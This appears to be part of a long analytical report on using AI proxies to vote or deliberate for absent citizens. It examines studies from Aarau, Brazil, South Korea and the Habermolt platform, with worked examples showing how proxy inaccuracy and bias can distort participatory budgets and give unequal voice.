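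Suppose three of C's four supporters don't vote. The seven remaining voters each get about 14 of the budget, so C's one remaining supporter cannot pay 40. A's supporters can still pay for A, which leaves 40 unspent. Aarau dealt with leftover money by raising everyone's share in small steps and running the method again. In the example, B becomes affordable next, so C loses.

| Who casts the ballots | Votes for A, B, C | Winners in order of votes | Winners under equal shares |
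|---|---|---|---|
| All ten people | 6, 5, 4 | A, B | A, C |
| Seven people; three of C's supporters abstain | 6, 5, 1 | A, B | A, B |
| Seven people and three faithful proxies | 6, 5, 4 | A, B | A, C |
| Seven people and three proxies that choose B | 6, 8, 1 | A, B | A, B |

If the AI proxies vote as the absentees would have, the original result returns. If they vote for B instead, perhaps because it is the kind of project most people like, C gets no funding and the absentees' own votes count against them. Turnout looks perfect because ten ballots have come in. Under equal shares, C still wins once the shares rise if only one of the three proxies switches to B, but it loses if two switch.

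In Aarau, each of the 1,703 voters held about CHF 29. A project called Wild Bees' Paradise cost CHF 20,000 and was the third most popular, with support from about 34 percent of voters. But its roughly 573 supporters held less than CHF 17,000 in total, so they could not have paid for it even if they had supported nothing else.

Equal shares funded 17 projects, while the standard method would have funded 7. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) report in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* that cheaper projects replaced Wild Bees' Paradise and a children's studio. Together, the cheaper projects had support from 75 percent of voters, compared with 50 percent for the two they replaced. The standard method would have funded only citywide projects and projects in the central district, according to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, a fact page on a website about equal shares.

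However, *Fair voting outcomes with impact and novelty compromises?* (Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2024) analysed 345 participatory budget votes and found that equal shares favours welfare, education and culture at the expense of infrastructure. That would not always suit poorer residents, who in Porto Alegre used the budget for paving and sewers. Such works are expensive, although a city can sometimes split them into stages.

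Equal shares also protects minorities only if they vote, because it divides the whole budget among the people who turn out. Porto Alegre's formula reserved money for poor districts however many of their residents voted. A group that often abstains therefore has more to gain from AI proxies under Aarau's rule than it would have had under Porto Alegre's.

### How the researchers made the AI ballots

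Before the vote, the city sent letters inviting citizens to take a survey, and about 3,600 people answered. They gave details such as age, education and district, placed themselves on a left–right scale and said which kinds of projects mattered to them. The survey also included a practice vote on five invented projects.

Majumdar and colleagues turned each person's answers into a short profile. They gave it to a language model with the list of projects and their costs, and asked which projects such a person would prefer. A basic profile might describe a 49-year-old Swiss man with a master's degree and no children, living in the Zelgli district. Fuller profiles added political views, preferred types of project and what the person wanted from the result, such as good value for money. For comparison, the researchers also simulated American voters in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and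 2020.

They measured fidelity by comparing projects in pairs. If someone preferred the cinema nights to the herb garden, the AI ballot scored a match if it also put the cinema nights higher. A score of 28 percent therefore does not mean that 28 percent of ballots were identical. The table also gives the estimated score of a ballot filled in at random, assuming no credit for ties. This estimate depends on the ballot format and the number of projects selected.

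| Vote | Options | People simulated | Average AI match | Random ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections | 2 | 17,010 | 84.5% | 50% |
| Aarau practice vote | 5 | 3,314 | 28.0% | 20–40% |
| Aarau real vote | 33 | 505 | 5.7% | 3–13% |

The AI did much better than chance only in the American elections, where the profile included the person's ideology and party. Those usually come close to determining whether someone votes for a Democrat or a Republican, but no similar label predicts whether someone would prefer a boule court or a clothes exchange. The comparison with random ballots is rough because the published averages combine several ballot formats, but in Aarau it gives little reason to trust a proxy with any one person's vote.

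The most useful information was people's stated project preferences, which they have to provide themselves. Leaving these out reduced the match by 18.1 percent, the largest drop, while leaving out their political interests reduced it by only 3.5 percent.

The AI's choices also depended on the ballot format. When the format changed, for example from choosing one project to distributing points, GPT-4o Mini's preferences stayed the same in 74 percent of comparisons, compared with 97 percent for people. Part of that gap comes from the study's design. People filled in only a points ballot in the real vote, and the researchers derived the other formats from it, which left little room for inconsistency.

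### Why the winners matched better than the ballots

The AI ballots did much better at reproducing the collective result. Under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, another proportional counting method, the winners matched by 69.9 percent on average, compared with about 26 percent for a random choice of 17 winners. The match was 31.6 percent higher than under the standard method, and still 22.8 percent higher when the researchers counted only as many equal-shares winners as the standard method produced.

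This is partly because random errors cancel out. If one proxy wrongly drops the cinema nights and another wrongly adds them, the total stays the same. The collective result can therefore be close to the truth even when most of the ballots are wrong.

Equal shares adds a second source of stability, because cheap projects need very few supporters. A remembrance project cost CHF 500, so 18 people could pay for it with their full shares, and it would win with almost any plausible set of ballots. Majumdar and colleagues found that about 83 percent of the winners stayed the same when they removed 80 percent of the voters at random. The high match is therefore partly a result of project prices. It shows that a city could use flawed AI ballots without changing many winners, but not that the proxies accurately represented people's preferences. If removing that many voters has so little effect, abstention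 also leaves less distortion for proxies to correct.

Errors that lean in one direction do not cancel out. In the American data for 2016, one candidate led by 4 points among the real respondents. The lead was 14 points when GPT-3.5 cast everyone's ballot and 9 points when GPT-4o Mini did, even though both models predicted most individual votes correctly.

Proxies are especially likely to err in the same direction if they all use the same model. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared the votes of 180 university students in Zurich on 24 city projects with votes by GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 simulating those students. The AI votes were less diverse than the students' and depended partly on the order in which the projects were listed. Giving the models each student's stated preferences reduced some of these biases. In the Aarau study, the smallest open model, Llama 3 8B, also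 kept choosing from a limited set of projects. Project C loses its funding in the ten-voter example because of this kind of drift, which would do the most harm to groups with unusual preferences.

### Votes for the less engaged

To study abstention, Majumdar and colleagues started with 252 people who had voted and answered surveys both before and after the vote. They treated the result from all 252 as the correct one. Then they removed people who seemed likely to abstain, measured how much the result changed, and replaced some or all of the missing ballots with AI ballots.

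The researchers measured recovery as the share of the lost match that the AI ballots restored. If the result without the absentees matches the full result by 60 percent, and AI ballots raise the match to 80 percent, the ballots have recovered half of the loss. As a control, they did the same with random groups of the same size.

The study identified three overlapping groups of likely abstainers: 126 people with low engagement, 115 with weak digital skills and 106 with low trust. When AI voted for 94 of the 126 less engaged people, it recovered up to 50 percent more of the loss than when it voted for random absentees. The advantage was about 40 percent for people with weak digital skills and 25 percent for people with low trust.

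These percentages look less impressive as numbers of projects. The table counts the corrections that AI ballots made to the set of winners under equal shares, either by restoring a project that had wrongly lost or by removing one that had wrongly won.

| Absent group | Projects corrected | Average for random groups of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | 2 | 1.3 |
| Weak digital skills | 3 | 2.2 |
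| Low trust | 3 | 2.4 |

In each case, the advantage over the random groups is less than one project. It also comes from a single election, with one set of people in each group, so a few different ballots could have changed the figures. Still, across both counting rules, AI votes for likely abstainers more often brought back projects that had lost because those people had not voted, while AI votes for random absentees more often removed projects that should not have won.

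The benefit also varied by district. Under equal shares, AI votes for likely abstainers did better than the random control in 15 of 17 districts, by as much as 22 points in Zelgli, and slightly worse in the other two. Under the standard method, they did worse in seven districts. Many of these district groups were tiny, since the sample had only 252 people. The district figures also do not show whether AI proxies represent poorer people less accurately, which Gudiño and colleagues were able to test more directly in Brazil.

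### The abstainers had voted

The study's main weakness is how it identifies abstainers. Everyone in the three groups had logged in, distributed ten points among projects and answered two surveys. They were less engaged, less skilled or less trusting than others in an unusually willing group, which made up only 15 percent of the voters.

The researchers used answers that only a participant could give. One of their survey questions on engagement asked why people took part in the vote. The questions on trust asked how satisfied people were with the result and whether they thought it represented the will of Aarau's residents. Someone may have answered no because their favourite project lost, which is different from distrusting the city so much that they never opened the ballot.

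People who stay away from both votes and surveys leave none of this information. The city may know their age and address, but not whether they would like a herb garden. The sample was also far from typical, as about 78 percent of the people in the data on the real vote leaned left and two thirds were in the two highest education categories. The missing preferences are a more serious gap than the uneven turnout in New York's and Chicago's budget votes. Those cities could at least compare voters with census data, but the census does not record which projects non-voters would have chosen.

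Researchers could fill part of this gap. Most of the 3,600 people who answered the first survey are not among the linked voters, and many of them probably did not vote, so they are much closer to real abstainers than the 252 are. A city could pay a random sample of them, and of residents who ignored the survey, to fill in the full ballot of 33 projects, and then compare their choices with the AI's. If the AI matched their choices as poorly as it matched those of voters, it would be hard to justify AI votes for abstainers as faithful to what they would choose.

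Scale is another difficulty. Likely abstainers made up at most half of the 252 people in the simulation, but about nine in ten eligible residents of Aarau did not vote. If each of them had received a proxy, AI would have cast roughly nine ballots for every human one, and the method of equal shares would have given the proxies about nine tenths of the budget. Any shared bias in the model would then have mattered more than the wishes of the people who voted.

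Majumdar and colleagues have in mind AI votes for people who would like to take part but lack the skills, engagement or trust, and do not advocate replacing people who choose to abstain. This resembles Verba's distinction between people who cannot participate and people who will not, and it is just as hard to apply. Someone with weak digital skills may well want help, but someone who distrusts the council might be appalled to learn that a computer had voted in their name, and their abstention may be the only sign of distrust the council ever gets. Consent would solve that problem, but asking for it requires contacting the people who are hardest to reach.

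Pournaras concludes from the study that human participation is irreplaceable. AI votes for people with an active profile did no better than AI votes for random absentees, so AI could not easily make up for losing the most committed voters. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that AI representation should aim to bring abstainers back to voting so that it is no longer needed.

### What newer models might change

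Majumdar and colleagues ran their tests in 2023 and 2025, and all six language models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The 2025 tests give some idea of what a better model changes. GPT-4o Mini matched individual ballots somewhat more closely than GPT-3.5, but its recovery of lost collective results was only 2.1 percent higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

A conventional neural network trained on the same profiles matched individual ballots slightly better than the language models did, which suggests that the profiles were the main limit on accuracy. If two people have the same age, education and opinion of green projects but want different things, no model can use that information to tell them apart. But GPT-4o Mini is a small model, so the test does not show how much a far stronger one could infer.

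A current AI agent could also ask people questions, which would probably help more than making better guesses from a form. People who abstain for lack of time might answer a few questions, but those who have lost interest in local politics might ignore them. Interviews would therefore improve proxies mainly for people who are already willing to take some part.

### Learning from earlier votes

A proxy could also learn from a person's past votes, which would require no new effort from that person. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, studied this in groups that make a long series of decisions. Each absent voter has a delegate that has learned their preferences and votes only for them. Delegates cannot transfer votes, so none can collect a large block.

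Some voting rules for repeated decisions give more weight to people who have recently lost. Under Perpetual Consensus, one of the rules Shah and colleagues tested, every voter starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 after each decision. The supporters of the winning option then lose a total weight equal to the number of voters, split equally among them. Suppose six of ten voters always want one thing and four always want another. The six win the first decision, so each of them drops to a weight of 1/3 while each of the other four rises to 2, and the four win the second. Over five decisions the six win three times and the four win twice, in proportion to their numbers.

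This pattern doesn't hold when people abstain. If three of the four stop voting and the rule counts only the people present, the one who remains wins one decision in seven instead of two in five. Shah and colleagues found more generally that with partial turnout, people went longer without getting anything they wanted, and influence became more unequal. When delegates voted for the people who abstained, most of the fairness measures did not differ significantly from those under full participation.

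This is a better case for AI votes than Aarau's, but it applies to a narrower group. A delegate can learn from the voting record of a committee member who misses some meetings because of illness or shift work, but a resident who has never voted has no such record. Delegates could help people who take part irregularly, who may well be poorer or busier than the regulars, while doing nothing for those who never take part. If a person's views changed during a long absence, the delegate would also keep voting according to the old ones.

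### Simulating a skewed meeting

An authority could limit how much a decision depends on who turns up, instead of adding votes for absentees. Cho and Wu (2026), in *AGORA*, tested this by simulating public meetings about bus routes. They created 64 artificial residents with different incomes, ages, disabilities and ways of travelling, and drew eight of them for each meeting. Some meetings were representative, while others overrepresented groups such as retired homeowners, wealthy older car owners, or poorer people who depend on buses.

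In each round, an AI planner proposed a set of routes, the simulated residents criticised and voted on it, and the planner revised it. In half of the runs, a plan also had to pass fixed tests: an average vote of at least 0.55 out of 1, no more than 20 percent of travel demand left unserved, and no group treated much worse than the average.

The make-up of the meeting had little effect on the average quality of the final plans, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Representative meetings tended to do better on fairness and in the worst cases. On the smaller of two test networks, the fixed tests made the plans from different meetings more alike. On the larger network, the same tests rejected most plans, so an agency would have to set the tests separately for each city.

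These results should not reassure a council whose hearings are full of homeowners. Cho and Wu ran each type of meeting only ten times per setting, so modest differences would be hard to detect. They call the simulation a tool for controlled comparisons, not a replica of real meetings. All the participants also used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini. If that model makes a retired homeowner and a bus passenger more alike than the real people are, as the Zurich results suggest it might, changing the mix of participants will appear to matter less than it does. Unlike the simulated residents, real ones can also threaten to vote councillors out.

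Cho and Wu suggest that an agency that cannot get balanced attendance could add a representative set of simulated residents as a safeguard. Their comments could draw attention to a neglected bus route, but would be based only on what someone had put in their profiles. If nobody had recorded that the hospital's night shift ends after the last bus, the comments would leave that out.

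## Predicting Brazilian citizens' policy choices with language models

The Aarau study had too few people to show whether AI votes represent some social groups less accurately than others. Gudiño and colleagues compared groups in Brazil, using policy choices that volunteers made during the 2022 presidential election. Their language models predicted about seven in ten choices correctly. The models were more accurate for left-wing and college-educated people than for conservatives and those without a college education, although the evidence on education is weaker than it first looks.

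### Choosing between two proposals

The volunteers used Brazucracia, a website that showed them two policy proposals at a time and asked which they preferred. For example, they might choose between measures to fight tax evasion and privatising state companies. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices, about 33 each, and reported their age, sex, education, political leaning and place of residence.

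The site drew its 67 proposals mainly from the programmes of the two leading candidates, the left-wing former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and the right-wing incumbent Jair Bolsonaro. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), the doctoral thesis of the study's lead author, includes the full list. Of the 67 proposals, 24 were only in Lula's programme, 21 were only in Bolsonaro's, 15 were in both, and the other seven came from a third candidate, Ciro Gomes.

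Gudiño and colleagues split the participants at random into two halves. For each choice by someone in the first half, they wrote a short description of the person, such as a young left-wing man with a degree living in urban Rio de Janeiro, followed by the two proposals and the one the person chose. They included each pair in both orders, because the order of options tends to affect language models' answers. They used these examples to fine-tune six models, adjusting part of each model's parameters to fit the new data. The models then predicted the choices of people in the second half from their descriptions alone.

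The main test therefore measured how well a model can guess a stranger's choices from a demographic profile. It did not include a proxy that had learned from its owner's answers.

Llama 2 predicted 76.7 percent of the choices correctly, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4 percent, Mistral 69.4 percent and Falcon 69.3 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. BERT, an older and much smaller model, did no better than chance. At 70 percent accuracy, a proxy that made all 33 of a typical participant's choices would get about ten wrong.

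Some of this accuracy may reflect the overall popularity of proposals rather than individual preferences. If 70 percent of people prefer cheaper medicines to privatisation, a model that always predicts cheaper medicines is right 70 percent of the time. The study did not compare the models with a rule that always picks the more popular proposal, so it is unclear how much they learned about differences between people.

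### The bundle rule

The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people back whatever their side proposes. It predicts that a left-wing participant will choose a proposal from Lula's programme and a conservative will choose one from Bolsonaro's.

The models beat the bundle rule in 21 of 24 comparisons, which covered six models, two kinds of participant and two candidates' proposals. The three exceptions all involved left-wing participants and Bolsonaro's proposals. For left-wing participants and Lula's proposals, every model was right at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the rule. The rule cannot predict a choice between two proposals from the same programme, where the models were right 65 to 77 percent of the time.

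These results support the argument for augmented democracy, that people's preferences don't fit neatly into party programmes. They are weaker evidence that a model can represent a particular person, because a model that had learned only which proposals were popular might also beat the bundle rule.

### Estimating what the whole group wants

To measure collective preferences, Gudiño and colleagues calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its pairings in which people chose it. A proposal that people chose in 30 of its 40 pairings has a win rate of 75 percent. The researchers then checked how well a small random sample reproduced the win rates of all 267 participants, with and without AI predictions for some of the people left out of the sample.

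A sample of 5 percent of the participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding predicted choices for another fifth of the participants, from a model trained on those 13 people, raised the figure to about 75 percent. When the sample was a quarter of the participants, adding predictions raised the figure by only 7 to 10 percentage points. In an earlier version of the paper, the predictions stopped helping once the sample reached 30 to 40 percent of the group.

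AI predictions are therefore most useful when an authority has heard from very few people. But the full group did not represent Brazil's population, because its members were volunteers and more of them were left-wing than conservative. The group's overall win rates depend most on its largest subgroups, so a model can match those rates well while badly misrepresenting a small subgroup.

### Whom the models predicted best

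All six models were more accurate for college-educated participants than for others, and for left-wing participants than for centrists or conservatives. The researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group before comparing accuracy, so the gaps are not simply due to a shortage of conservatives in the training data.

The paper shows each group's accuracy only in charts, but it reports a t-statistic for each gap. The t-statistic is the difference in accuracy divided by its estimated random error, and a value above about 2 usually counts as statistically significant. In every comparison below, accuracy was higher for the first group named.

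| Model | College-educated vs others | Left-wing vs conservative | Left-wing vs centrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.0 | 20.6 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2 | 11.8 | 26.5 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3 | 14.0 | 12.6 | 4.9 |
| Mistral | 14.9 | 30.8 | 8.7 |
| Falcon | 4.1 | 26.0 | 9.6 |
| Gemma | 7.6 | 19.4 | 9.4 |

The earlier version covered four of these models. Its values for GPT-3.5 Turbo were slightly different (8.6, 18.8 and 7.6), and its values for the other three were the same. The gaps by education and political leaning appeared in the earlier abstract but not in the later one.

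These statistics are probably much too large. The researchers resampled their data 100 times to estimate random error, and the published p-values are consistent with a test that treated every resample as a separate observation. Resampling the same people adds no information about them. If the test worked this way, the true statistics are about a tenth of those in the table. The statistic for the education gap would then be between 0.4 and 1.5, which is not significant for any model. The statistic for the gap between left-wing and conservative participants would still be above 2 for four of the six models.

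The gap by political leaning is therefore fairly convincing, while the gap by education is only suggestive. The education gap is in the same direction for all six models, but they were all predicting the same people's choices. Education and leaning may also be correlated, since the researchers balanced only one characteristic at a time.

Results for other characteristics were mixed. Three models were more accurate for younger people, and the other three showed no significant difference by age. Three models were more accurate for women and two for men. Language models also don't always represent educated people best. In an American study by Santurkar and colleagues, cited by Gudiño and colleagues, models most closely matched the opinions of young, low-income people without a high school education.

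### Equal uptake, unequal voice

When AI proxies represent some people less accurately than others, political voice is unequal even if everyone takes part. Suppose every resident of the imaginary town, with its 1,000 well-resourced and 1,000 poorer residents, now has an AI proxy. The council asks whether to spend its transport money on cycle lanes or a bus route. All the well-resourced residents want the cycle lanes and all the poorer ones want the bus, so a direct vote would be a tie.

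Suppose the proxies vote correctly for 80 percent of well-resourced residents and 65 percent of poorer ones.

| | Votes for cycle lanes | Votes for the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced residents' proxies | 800 | 200 |
| Poorer residents' proxies | 350 | 650 |
| Total | 1,150 | 850 |

The cycle lanes win by 300 votes. The participation gap is zero and both groups have a representation ratio of 1, so neither measure would detect the problem.

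In a vote between two options, a wrong vote does more harm than a missing one because it goes to the other side. A proxy that is right with probability *p* adds an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 votes to its owner's side. That is 0.6 of a vote for each well-resourced resident, whose proxy is right 80 percent of the time, and 0.3 for each poorer one, whose proxy is right 65 percent of the time. The 15-point gap in accuracy therefore halves the poorer residents' voice relative to the others, and it would take more than 2,000 of them to outvote 1,000 well-resourced residents. If the proxies were right 75 and 70 percent of the time, the poorer residents would still have a fifth less voice.

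Real groups are rarely unanimous, but the same formula applies to their majorities. If 60 percent of a group want the bus and 40 percent don't, the bus has a true lead of 20 points. Proxies that are right 65 percent of the time shrink that lead to 6 points.

When turnout is low, official figures show a council which districts it hasn't heard from. Here, the council would receive 2,000 ballots and see no sign of a problem.

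### Newer models and demographic profiles

The models in the Brazilian experiment are far weaker than those of late 2026. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested six recent models, mainly GPT-6-sol, on South Korean policy questions. They created 640 fictional citizens with different ages, sexes, education levels, regions and life stories. Each citizen chose between two positions on each of eight national survey questions. The researchers then compared the answers with those of real Koreans in the same demographic groups.

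The simulated answers differed from the real ones by 29 percentage points on average and were too uniform. Every simulated citizen preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61 percent of real respondents. With the original questionnaire, two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair of answers 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people who shared those characteristics.

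The simulated differences between groups were often wrong as well. Of 110 comparisons in which one real group favoured a position more than another, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in 49, differed in the opposite direction in 51, and tied in 10. For example, real people aged 60 and over were slightly more likely than people in their twenties to favour stronger penalties for environmental damage, but the simulated 60-and-over group was the least likely of any age group to favour them.

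Adding such proxies for an underrepresented group could therefore turn the group's own votes against it, as in the ten-voter example.

More detailed profiles did not solve the problem. The average gap was 41 points when the model had no information about the person, 30 when it had the four demographic facts, and 31 when it also had a full life story. The other five models were 23 to 31 points from the real answers, and none got the direction right in a majority of the group comparisons.

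The Brazilian models probably did better because Gudiño and colleagues trained them on real people's answers to the same set of proposals, which Jang and colleagues did not do. A city could follow the Brazilian approach, but it would first have to poll a sample of residents on the issues in question, and the Brazilian results suggest that AI predictions add little to a large poll.

### Proxies built from a person's own answers

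Supporters of AI proxies can reply that these faults come from relying on demographic profiles. A proxy that learns from its owner's answers doesn't have to guess what a typical 60-year-old thinks. In Aarau, people's stated project preferences were the most useful part of their profiles.

A second Brazilian test gives this reply some support. Gudiño and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo each participant's demographic profile and some of their choices, then had it predict their other choices. These predictions improved the estimate of the group's preferences more than predictions for new people did. However, the researchers measured the improvement only for the group as a whole and did not report whether using a person's own answers narrowed the gaps by education or political leaning, which matters most for unequal voice.

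Jang and colleagues used personal answers differently, to simulate a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll in which a panel of citizens studied and discussed whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. Depending on the model, 29 to 89 percent of the agents that took a side wanted to resume construction, compared with 57 percent of the real panel.

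The researchers then gave each agent its respondent's real answer and ran the debate. Support for resuming construction ended at 43 to 54 percent, closer to the panel's final 59 percent than without the real answers, but mostly because the agents took the side they were told to take. A proxy also has to respond to new information, which is harder than copying a known answer. The real panel's support rose from 57.0 to 59.3 percent after it heard presentations and read about the issue. When the agents without the real answers read short summaries of both sides' arguments, support fell in five of the six models, by up to 28 points.

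*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) found a similar problem with values when it compared discussions among groups of five AI agents with real citizens' assemblies on 12 topics. The agents' starting views were only about a third as varied as the human participants'. In a small follow-up on three topics, Flechtner sorted real participants into five clusters by their survey answers and gave each agent the values of one cluster. This made the agents' views more varied than those of real people.

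But the agents still changed their minds differently from people. In the human assemblies, discussion brought people's policy preferences closer together more than their underlying values and beliefs. The agents moved closer on values and beliefs, while their preferences barely changed. The follow-up covered only 60 discussions, and each agent represented a cluster of people rather than an individual. Its results suggest that starting from real answers can keep simulated citizens from being too alike without making them respond to arguments as the people they represent would.

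### What interviews add, and who gives them

Interviews give a proxy more information than survey answers do. Blom (2025), in *Filling the Empty Chair*, a master's thesis written with the city of Rotterdam, built AI "digital representatives" that spoke for citizens in policy discussions with civil servants. Those based on detailed interview transcripts kept the nuance of people's views and influenced the discussion. Those based on ordinary municipal documents were inadequate, because officials had already removed most of what people had said. In one housing project, the city had reduced children's detailed ideas to three general recommendations.

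Civil servants can judge whether a representative is convincing, but not whether it is right about the person it represents. Blom recruited interviewees from his own social network and acknowledges that they probably resembled him in education and social background. The people a city hears from least may also refuse an interview. Turnout in Rotterdam ranges from 60 percent in the northern district of Hillegersberg to 21 percent in Carnisse-Zuiderpark.

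If interviews make proxies more accurate, people who give interviews gain voice. Suppose that everyone in the imaginary town has a proxy based on a demographic profile that is right 65 percent of the time, and that an interview raises this to 80 percent. If 60 percent of well-resourced residents and 21 percent of poorer ones give an interview, as in the Rotterdam turnout figures, average accuracy rises to 74 and 68 percent. By the earlier formula, each well-resourced resident's voice grows from 0.30 to 0.48 of a vote and each poorer resident's from 0.30 to 0.36. Both groups are better represented than before, but each well-resourced resident now has about a third more voice than each poorer one.

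Personal data from other sources could have the same effect, since people produce very different amounts of text and video that a proxy could learn from, as Gudiño and colleagues note.

Gudiño-Rosero also warns that a government could use detailed profiles of people's political views to monitor or manipulate them, and suggests collecting as little data as possible, since basic demographic facts were enough for useful predictions about the group. But Gudiño-Rosero argues that we should ask whom a proxy is accurate for.

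A city could answer that question by surveying randomly chosen residents, as in the survey that would test Aarau's AI votes. It could build each person's proxy from half of their answers, test it on the other half, and publish the accuracy for each income and education group next to the result for everyone. If the proxies were less accurate for poorer residents, the city could pay for longer interviews with them, or have proxies ask their owners before voting on anything uncertain. Asking owners would take the most time from the worst-represented residents, because their proxies would ask the most questions.

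## Habermolt, a public platform for AI proxies

Habermolt is a website where anyone can create an AI proxy to take part in public debates for them, then read and correct what it wrote. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, two software engineers, built it in 2026 during a research fellowship. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May of that year, 159 proxies had written 2,404 opinions in 140 debates. The platform is a research experiment, so its results are not binding.

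Proxies that wrote without consulting their owners produced noticeably similar opinions, and very few owners corrected one. Habermolt has published no data on its users' education or income. A German experiment suggests that just mentioning AI would discourage some people from joining a public debate.

### From interview to weekly email

A new user starts by chatting with their proxy, a language model instructed to learn what the person values. It saves what it learns in a plain-text memory that it reuses in every debate. People who already run their own AI agent can connect it instead.

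The questions can influence the answers. Habermolt's builders give the example of a debate on banning social media for under-15s, in which a parent will lean towards a ban if asked about children's mental health, but against it if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

The owner also sets a "heartbeat", how often the proxy looks for new debates. At each heartbeat, the proxy checks the open debates and joins those where it rates its memory as sufficient. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences, under instructions not to hedge or present both sides. The owner may not know the debate exists. Owners can also choose a debate themselves, and the proxy then interviews them on that topic before writing anything.

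Each proxy ranks a list of possible group statements and can add one of its own. The platform combines the rankings with the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. A statement wins if a majority of proxies rank it above each of the others. If there are three statements and the majorities form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method ignores the narrowest majority. When a proxy adds a statement, the platform puts it in the middle of every other proxy's ranking until that proxy's next heartbeat, so the winner can change at any time.

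Each week, a language model compares a proxy's recent actions with the proxy's memory and picks the one most likely to misrepresent its owner. The owner gets an email about that action, with a link to a page where they can edit the text, ask for a rewrite or withdraw it. Because this check treats the memory as correct, it can miss misrepresentations caused by errors in the memory. If the interview wrongly recorded that a tenant opposes rent control, an opinion against rent control would appear to match the tenant's views.

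### People stay present in the Habermas Machine

Habermolt adapts the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts possible group statements, and another selects the best by predicting how each person would rank them. The participants then rank the selected statements themselves, criticise the winner, rank the revised versions, and choose between the original and the top revision. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports that, in tests with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. A wrong prediction in the Habermas Machine gives people worse statements to rank, but on Habermolt the AI proxy's ranking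 is its owner's vote unless the owner changes it.

The Habermas Machine's designers also checked whose views its statements reflected. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first versions weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority views more weight than that. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) points out that participants' own positions were still more likely to move towards the majority's.

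The Habermas Machine requires people to take part themselves, which takes about 15 minutes per question. The average Habermolt proxy has written about 15 opinions, so its owner would have needed nearly four hours to deliberate on the same questions with the Habermas Machine. Defenders of mediation think the time is well spent. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should support people's reasoning while they exchange arguments and reach conclusions themselves. But a parent with two jobs may not have four hours, and people like her have the most to gain from a proxy that represents them well.

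### Opinions that sound alike

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, because they could not directly measure whether proxies said what their owners would have said. They converted every opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, where 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

| How the proxy wrote the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
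|---|---|---|
| From memory, without asking the owner | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent the owner runs elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the proxies met the researchers' threshold for a substantial memory, but that threshold was only 200 characters, about 35 words. The agents that owners ran elsewhere probably used a wider range of models, yet their opinions were just as alike. This suggests that language models in general tend to give similar answers on such topics.

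The result for interviews is promising but rests on only 33 opinions. People who choose a debate and are interviewed about it may also have more unusual views on the topic than people whose proxies join on their own. A better test would have each proxy write an opinion from memory, then interview its owner and write again. Similarity is also an indirect measure of fidelity, since similar opinions sometimes reflect real agreement.

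Proxies with longer memories wrote opinions that were slightly more like the others in the debate, with a rank correlation of 0.15. This weakens the worry that people who leave more data behind will automatically get better proxies. On Habermolt, answering questions about the issue at hand seemed to help, but this takes the owner's attention every time. Without those answers, a proxy probably falls back on the model's usual view.

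The group statements had a similar weakness. Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's procedure with nine other ways of writing a statement, using ten debates and two AI judges. The judges rated Habermolt's statements the most representative, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A statement like "AI systems should be transparent and accountable", which doesn't say who should do what, would score 2. Statements from a model that was simply asked to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. One judge rated those statements far less representative than Habermolt's, and the other only slightly less.

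A bland statement would be of little use to a council. Even the scores for representativeness are uncertain, because the judges compared statements with the proxies' profiles and opinions without asking the proxies' owners. A statement that reflects errors in those profiles can therefore still score well.

### Few owners correct their proxies

Of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted proxies had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their proxies submitted or never read it.

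*Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a Cooperative AI Foundation article by Low and Duys, blames the low stakes, since people have no reason to check what their proxy said in a debate that won't change anything. Low and Duys first treated revision as an afterthought, but concluded that getting people to come back is at least as hard as representing them accurately. A proxy in a real dispute over rent would probably attract more attention, but real stakes don't guarantee it. Only about 9 percent of eligible residents voted on Aarau's actual budget.

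Over 22 days, users sent their proxies only 15 criticisms, in 12 exchanges. Some thought the proxy had put their view too strongly, and one changed the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted to add a second position that the proxy had left out. Nine exchanges ended with a saved revision, and in two of those the user had added substantial text by hand.

The other three users gave up. One had objected to a proposal for world government by pointing to the failure of Soviet central planning. The rewrite acknowledged this failure but still argued for world government. About half of the exchanges followed an email in which the researchers flagged risky opinions for review, so users would probably have made even fewer corrections without those emails.

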